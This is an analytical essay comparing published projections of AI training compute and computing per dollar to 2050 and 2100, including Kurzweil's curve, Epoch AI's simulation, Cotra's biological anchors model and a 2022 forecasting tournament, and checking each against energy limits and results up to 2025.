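In the last row, a fourfold productivity gain would be enough, but the 1.4- to 2-fold gain that technical workers reported in a METR survey would not. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in the first half of 2026.

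Other measurements from the laboratories are difficult to convert into estimates of research progress. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* showing that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of Claude Code, and that output per person has risen eightfold. But more code does not mean proportionally more discoveries, and Anthropic is assessing its own product. Its comparison of research decisions is more relevant to research progress. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

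Results from an outside test are less favourable. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, METR found that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, and that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work. That comes to about 5,600 hours, or three years of work for one person, most of it spent on ideas that failed. AI agents had made only small contributions.

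Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The agents may quickly find the easy improvements and then slow down. For example, no improvement can use more than 100% of a chip's peak speed.

In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate among superforecasters, who have exceptional records of prediction, was 8%.

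### Experiments, factories and lead times

AI researchers still need computers to test their ideas. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If ten times as many researchers share the same machines, many will have to wait. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well additional researchers can make up for scarce compute, with inconclusive results. Cunningham and his colleagues consider scarce compute one of the main reasons an acceleration might not happen.

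Higher revenue could relieve the shortage by paying for more chips. Several loops can together produce an acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone. Cunningham and his co-authors include this effect in their theory but have not yet estimated its size, and they leave hardware research to future work. They also mention local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

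Chip research depends even more on physical work. Engineers have to make a new kind of transistor, measure it, and adjust hundreds of manufacturing steps until enough chips work. If this physical work takes half the development time, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the delay before an improvement makes further research more productive is one of three quantities that govern the self-improvement loop, along with the size of the benefit and the growing difficulty of research.

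*GATE* models the price of new computing capacity as rising steeply with the speed of construction. Under the default settings, adding capacity at a rate of 50% of the existing stock per year makes each unit 3.75 times as expensive, and a rate of 100% makes it ten times as expensive. This looks too pessimistic for recent years, because global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year while the price of an H100 has fallen. But part of that growth came from diverting factory capacity from other products, and only a limited amount can be diverted.

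Factory delays affect projections for 2050 much more than those for 2100. If AI took over all chip research in 2040 and there were no delays, *GATE*'s exponents for labour imply that computing per dollar would rise 10,000-fold by about 2049. If factories limited progress to one doubling every two years, it would rise only 32-fold by 2050 and reach 10,000-fold around 2067.

A 10,000-fold gain from today's level is also roughly the most that electricity costs would allow with conventional chips, on the more optimistic estimate of their energy efficiency. Human researchers alone could come close to that limit by 2100, since even the lowest row of the earlier table reaches 7,600-fold. AI might therefore mainly help computing per dollar reach the limit several decades sooner. To raise the figure for 2100 much further, AI would have to make electricity far cheaper or develop a different kind of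 computer.

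## Published projections to 2050 and 2100, compared

Four published projections give figures specific enough to check: Ray Kurzweil's curve of computing per dollar, a simulation by Epoch AI, Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines, and a forecasting tournament. Kurzweil's curve projects the price of computing, while the other three and Nesov's slowdown path each imply a size for the largest training run in 2050. The highest estimate is ten million times the lowest.

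### Kurzweil's curve

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Kurzweil (2001) plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought with each of 49 twentieth-century calculating machines. The line curved upwards on his logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth would have been straight. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He attributed this acceleration to feedback, because people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more effective, and it then improves faster. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but he counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology in his series and thought a sixth would continue the curve.

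*Ray Kurzweil* (2004), a post on the blog A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way, lists Kurzweil's predictions that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain in 2023 and of the whole human race in 2049. One cent would buy the same capacities in 2037 and 2059. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his 2005 book estimates the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10^26 calculations per second, or roughly 10^16 each, and predicts that $1,000 will buy that total by the mid-2040s.

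Kurzweil's own data contradict the 2023 claim. In Bessemer Venture Partners' interview *AI escape velocity*, he gave the latest point on his chart as 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. That is 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000, about one-eightieth of what one brain requires. Reaching 10^26 by 2049 would require computing per dollar to double every eight months for 26 years. His chart shows an average doubling time of 1.6 years since 1939, and the recent figure for AI chips is 1.7 years. At the AI-chip rate, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second around 2090.

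Energy is a bigger obstacle. At Ho and colleagues' ceiling for conventional chips, a machine performing 10^26 16-bit operations per second would draw

10^26 FLOP/s ÷ (2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J) ≈ 3.4 × 10^11 watts

or 340 gigawatts, the output of several hundred nuclear reactors. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $1,000 every tenth of a second. With 4-bit operations it would still draw about 21 gigawatts.

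Kurzweil's "calculations" may be simpler than a FLOP. But even if each one erased a single bit at Landauer's bound, the machine he projects for 2049 would draw 290 kilowatts and use $1,000 of electricity in a day and a half. His projection would therefore require reversible computing or almost free energy, as well as a much faster fall in chip prices.

One of his aggregate forecasts looks better. The book assumed that the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, and AI capital spending alone is already close to that. It also assumed that $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. Together, these assumptions meant that each year's new machines would perform 10^26 calculations per second, matching all human brains. If price-performance grew 49% a year from 2023, $1,000 would buy only about a thirtieth of the forecast amount in 2031. But the total computing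 power of AI chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace yearly production would reach 10^26 calculations per second around 2035. Higher spending would have made up for most of the shortfall in price-performance.

Kurzweil's conclusions about AI need further assumptions. He dated the "singularity", a rupture in human history caused by machine intelligence, to 2045, when he expected the computing capacity produced each year to be a billion times that of all human brains. AI Impacts saw no reason why the singularity should come at that point rather than when the two were equal. Kurzweil agreed that AI would also need software, and expected it to come from studying the brain, because brain-scanning data were doubling every year. AI Impacts objects that he never compared this progress with hardware progress in terms of years, so he has not shown that the software would be ready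 in time.

### Epoch AI's 2022 simulation

In 2022, Epoch AI simulated how large AI training runs would become if the trends of the previous 70 years continued. Training compute had doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and every six months since. The faster trend requires budgets to grow much faster than the economy, so the simulation slows growth towards the older rate around an uncertain "reversion date".

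Epoch AI took the possible dates from three scenarios for the price of computing, following a 2018 analysis by Ryan Carey. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Carey expected the fast trend to end between about 2021 and 2028.

| Scenario | Time for price to fall tenfold | Fast trend continues for | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 8 years | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | 12 years | 20% |
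| Bullish | 4 years | 18 years | 5% |

The growth rate in year t is a weighted geometric mean of the fast and slow rates:

growth rate = fast^w × slow^(1−w)

w = exp(−(t − 2022)² ÷ (2 × (R − 2022)²))

If the reversion date R is 2030, the weight on the fast trend falls from 1 in 2022 to 0.61 in 2030 and 0.14 in 2038. Epoch AI describes the weight at the reversion date as one half, but the formula gives 0.61, so the slowdown comes slightly later than described. The researchers drew 10,000 paths with different reversion dates and growth rates.

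| Year | Median largest run (FLOP) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | 5 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^29 |
| 2040 | 3 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^34 |
| 2050 | 1.8 × 10^35 | 6 × 10^31 to 7 × 10^38 |
| 2080 | 2 × 10^43 | 10^39 to 1.5 × 10^48 |

The interval for 2025 was too low. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP that year, more than three times the upper end and six times the median. Part of the error was in the starting point, since working back from the 2025 median at the fast rate gives about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for 2022, half of what Google had already used to train PaLM that spring. The remaining factor of three came from faster growth than projected. The weights also look too pessimistic. Computing per dollar has since grown 40% to 50% a year, which matches or slightly exceeds the middle scenario, while the bearish scenario implies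 only 21%.

For 2050 the simulation errs in the opposite direction and is too high. Its median is about 25% above the 1.45 × 10^35 FLOP that conventional chips could perform at 16-bit precision with a year of the world's energy. At 4-bit precision, the projected run would still use more than 7% of that energy. The median for 2080 is impossible for any computer that erases information. The world's energy use in 2021 would allow about 1.7 × 10^41 bit erasures at Landauer's bound, and the projected run has over 100 times as many operations.

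The simulation produces such numbers because it includes neither a budget nor a physical limit. Even between 2070 and 2080, its median doubles every 14 months. If budgets grew 3% a year and computing per dollar grew 40% a year, the computing they buy would double every 23 months. Epoch AI called the results "projections, not predictions" and warned that growth might become much slower than the old 20-month doubling once budgets could grow only as fast as the economy.

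### Cotra's model

In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25.

Her model first estimates how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she used the human brain as evidence that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computing had gone into producing it. She called the several reasonable answers biological anchors. The table is based on a summary by Epoch AI.

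| Anchor | Training is comparable to | Median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 |
| Genome | A network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network with feedback in 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | A brain-like network with feedback in 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 |
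| Evolution | The computing of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has improved it. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that learns to run a research project might have to wait months for it. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. She gave the medium horizon 30% of the weight, the short and long horizons a combined 35%, genome and evolution 10% each, and lifetime 5%. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

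The other half of the model estimates how much compute a developer could buy. Computing per dollar starts at 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, doubles every 2.5 years and levels off at 10^24. Spending on the largest run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output, a limit based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. That economy was worth about $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3% a year. For 2050 this gives

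4 × 10^17 × 2^10 ≈ 4 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar

1% of $51 trillion ≈ $510 billion

largest run ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP

The spending cap already matters by then, since doubling every two years would otherwise have raised spending to $5.8 trillion.

By 2100, both caps apply. The next table extends the price trend from 2025 at different rates, with and without the cap. The capped values follow a logistic curve, as Cotra's did.

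| Computing per dollar doubles every | FLOP per dollar in 2100, trend alone | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 × 10^28 | 10^24 |
| 2.5 years | 4 × 10^26 | 10^24 |
| 3 years | 10^25 | 9 × 10^23 |
| 4.1 years | 10^23 | 10^23 |

Shortening the doubling time from three years to two multiplies the uncapped figure by about 6,000 but hardly changes the capped one. Cotra's value for 2100 therefore comes from her guess about where progress stops. With spending at 1% of output, or $2.2 trillion, the largest run would use about 2 × 10^36 FLOP.

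Her cap on computing per dollar may also be too high. The cost of electricity limits conventional chips to about 10^22 FLOP per dollar at 16 bits, or 2 × 10^23 at 4 bits. At her assumed rate, computing per dollar would pass the 16-bit limit around 2061. Replacing her cap with that limit would cut the largest run in 2100 to about 2 × 10^34 FLOP. She trusted the price forecast only until about 2040 and thought a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change her mind.

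*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised the probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and moved Cotra's median from 2050 to 2040. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, a better chance that short-horizon training would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress in AI. She also raised her starting price-performance almost tenfold, because newer chips were two to three times as fast as the one she had used, large customers paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and developers were using half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. With the higher start and the same growth rate, the largest training run in 2050 would use about 2 × 10^33 FLOP.

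### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar took the answers to questions that resembled the inputs to Cotra's model and put them into the model. About 30 superforecasters answered each of these questions.

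| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (2022 revision) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on that run doubles every | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute needed for a fixed result halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

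The tournament's questions did not match Cotra's exactly. Participants forecast the retail price of a widely used processor, while Cotra allowed for bulk discounts and for chip designs suited to AI. Their forecasts for algorithms covered only image recognition and only until 2030, which may explain why algorithms were the only input on which the superforecasters were more optimistic than she was.

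The forecasts about hardware and spending soon proved too low. According to Hadshar, by 2023 the best computing per dollar was already above both Cotra's figure for 2025 and the upper end of the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024. The largest training run already cost more than the superforecasters had expected for 2024. Their written arguments show that some teams used outdated prices, and so predicted that computing would cost more in the future than it already did. Many forecast spending by applying a modest multiplier to the current cost. One argument was that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off a surge of investment.

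Extending the medians to 2050 gives

7 × 10^17 × 2^(26/4.1) ≈ 6 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar

$35 million × 2^(26/8.4) ≈ $300 million

largest run ≈ 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP

That is only 34 times the size of Grok 4's training run, and the Colossus 2 data centre could complete a run of that size in about eleven months. The figure is almost certainly far too low as a forecast of the largest training run in 2050.

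### The five paths in 2050

Kurzweil's price and Nesov's path need converting before they can be compared with the other projections. At Kurzweil's price, a dollar of hardware used for three years at a third of its peak speed would perform about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Nesov's path reaches a peak speed of about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP/s in 2050, so a run of three and a half months at 40% of that peak would perform about 9 × 10^31 FLOP. If the system costs $140 billion and lasts four years, the run's share of the cost is about $10 billion.

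The last column divides the energy for the run, at Ho and colleagues' 16-bit ceiling, by the world's energy use in 2021.

| Projection for 2050 | FLOP per dollar | Spending on the run | Largest run (FLOP) | Share of world energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 3 × 10^30 | None given | None: a price only | |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Not separated | Not separated | 2 × 10^35 | 125% |
| Cotra, higher 2022 start | 4 × 10^21 | $510 billion | 2 × 10^33 | 1.4% |
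| Cotra, 2020 | 4 × 10^20 | $510 billion | 2 × 10^32 | 0.14% |
| Nesov | 9 × 10^21 | $10 billion | 9 × 10^31 | 0.06% |
| Tournament | 6 × 10^19 | $300 million | 2 × 10^28 | 0.00001% |

Most of the gap between Cotra's projection and the tournament's comes from spending. Her 2020 figure is about 12,000 times the tournament's. The price of computing accounts for a factor of 7, and the budget for a factor of 1,700. The gap narrows later in the century because her caps take effect. If the superforecasters' trends continued until 2100, the largest run would use about 5 × 10^33 FLOP, roughly 450 times less than hers.

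Epoch AI's median is about 900 times Cotra's because its simulation doesn't limit the budget. At Cotra's 2050 price for computing, a training run of Epoch AI's median size would cost $440 trillion, about twice world output that year if the economy grows 3% annually. Even at the price implied by Nesov's path, it would cost $21 trillion, nearly a tenth of world output.

Cotra and Nesov project training runs of nearly the same size, but mostly by coincidence. Cotra expected a developer to spend 50 times as much on the run as Nesov's path implies, but Nesov's price for computing is about 20 times lower, which offsets most of that difference. Their agreement is weak evidence that 10^32 FLOP is the right order of magnitude. Combining Nesov's price with Cotra's budget would give about 4 × 10^33 FLOP.

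Apart from Kurzweil's, the prices in the table differ by a factor of about 150. Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives a much wider range for 2050, 100-fold either way, so past forecasting errors offer little reason to prefer one of these prices to another. Kurzweil's price is more than 300 million times the next highest.

Results for 2025 distinguish the projections better. Cotra's 2020 inputs give a training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP for that year (4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar × $1 billion), close to Grok 4's 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's median was too low by a factor of six, though it was published two years later. The tournament's inputs give only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for 2024, about what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 in 2022.

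Cotra's success was also partly luck, because two errors roughly cancelled out. At the H100's roughly 10^18 FLOP per dollar, Grok 4's training used about $500 million worth of hardware, so she had estimated price-performance about 2.5 times too low and spending about twice too high. By the same accounting, her revised figure for computing per dollar in 2025 was nearly four times too high. One accurate figure five years ahead is weak evidence about 2050, when her result depends on a spending cap that no developer has come close to reaching.

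### How the dates for transformative AI move

Hadshar kept Cotra's estimates of the compute required and replaced only the inputs for prices, spending and algorithms. The aggressive and conservative rows in the table use the ends of the superforecasters' 90% ranges.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Tournament, aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
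| Tournament, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Tournament, conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The percentages are probabilities that a developer could afford the necessary compute. With Cotra's inputs, better algorithms would let one FLOP in 2050 do as much as roughly 140 to 5,800 FLOP in 2025, depending on the anchor and before any caps. A run of 2 × 10^32 FLOP would then be equivalent to about 3 × 10^34 to 1 × 10^36 FLOP with 2025 algorithms. The median requirement is 2 × 10^34 FLOP, so the model gives a probability near one half.

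Cutting the largest training run's compute 12,000-fold lowers the probability of transformative AI by 2050 only from 46% to 20%. Faster algorithmic progress in the tournament's inputs partly offsets the cut. The estimates of required compute also span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and the cut shifts compute by only about four. Because the estimates vary so widely, someone confident in one anchor would get very different dates. If short-horizon training is enough, transformative AI could arrive soon even with the tournament's slow hardware growth.

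With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their own median forecast in a survey at the end of the tournament was 3.75%. Their definition was easier to meet than Cotra's, since it required world output to grow more than 15% in one year rather than double every two and a half years, which is 32% a year. They gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace human labour or would bring a comparable transformation. Most of the disagreement must therefore concern what happens once developers can afford the compute.

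These survey answers are not entirely consistent. The superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, although the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070. The experts were even less consistent, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Small probabilities are hard to judge precisely, but the superforecasters' answers are clearly far below the model's result.

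### Objections to the anchors

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, rejected the whole method. He saw no reason why the compute that evolution or a brain uses should predict what an artificial system needs. He also expected researchers to find a new approach before brute-force training became affordable, which would make the projected dates too late.

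Astral Codex Ten replied in 2026 that no such change of approach had happened and that progress had come mainly from more compute, as Cotra assumed. It added that the choice of anchors mattered less than critics thought, because the very high and very low ones cancel out. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the median date. This is a good defence of the median but not of the spread, which a forecaster needs to estimate the chance of transformative AI within ten years. Yudkowsky may have been right that Cotra's dates were too late, although events have not supported his reason.

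*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* accepts the anchors but criticises the inputs for prices, spending and algorithms. Cotra entered each as a single number, so her final probabilities leave out her uncertainty about them. A reader replied that including it would make both very early and very late dates more likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who had worked on the GPU plateau study, also criticised the single numbers and guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed.

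He was right about the algorithms. Astral Codex Ten cites a report card by John Crox, in which Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, compared with an actual rate of 10.7-fold. Cotra assumed algorithms would improve about 30% a year, while Crox used Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold annual gain. She based her figure mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, then lowered it because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a general ability. She said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

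Putting Epoch AI's rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model moves its date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030. The correction is more reliable for the next few years than for 2050, because a threefold gain every year cannot continue for decades.

The criticism of the hardware trend has held up less well so far. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argued that computing per dollar had recently doubled only every 3.5 years, and gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. Cotra had chosen 2.5 years as a compromise between that recent trend and the faster one before it. The price-performance of AI chips has since doubled every 1.7 to 2 years, faster than she assumed. But much of that improvement came from gains that designers can make only once, so the criticism may still prove right about 2050.

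Another reader of the same post expected a slowdown for a separate reason, because the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. TSMC's Fab 18 cost $17 billion in 2020, when world output was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year by around 2080. A second reader replied that each factory also makes far more computing power than the last, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly constant, and that companies could build smaller factories. The first reader, who works in the industry, answered that smaller factories are much less efficient and that some machines cannot be scaled down at all. This argument cannot be used to date a slowdown, but it shows that chip budgets cannot keep growing at their past rate until 2100.

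The blogger Nostalgebraist thought that Cotra's model mainly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, since if computing keeps getting cheaper, it will eventually pass any anchor, even one based on all of evolution. Astral Codex Ten responds that the model is still useful because it calculates when this would happen, and that AI now seems likely to reach human level before the end of Moore's law matters. That response is fair for dates before 2040, but Nostalgebraist has the better case for 2100, because the result then depends on where Cotra set the cap on computing per dollar.

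Other objections concern the assumption that compute is the main obstacle. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky pointed out that developers must also give an AI an enormous number of attempts at the right tasks, and some work may be too slow or too poorly defined for that. But an AI could learn a long task as a series of short ones. For example, one that can always write a good next sentence might produce a whole essay without any training on essays. Karnofsky thought the forecasting model was more likely to give dates that are too late than too early.

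The lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, has now been partly tested. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, Grok 4's training in 2025 was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, ten times the anchor's median. The world economy is still growing at an ordinary pace, so a lifetime's worth of computing was probably not enough, although a new system could take years to affect growth. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it would pass the short-horizon anchor's median of 10^32 FLOP in 2028.
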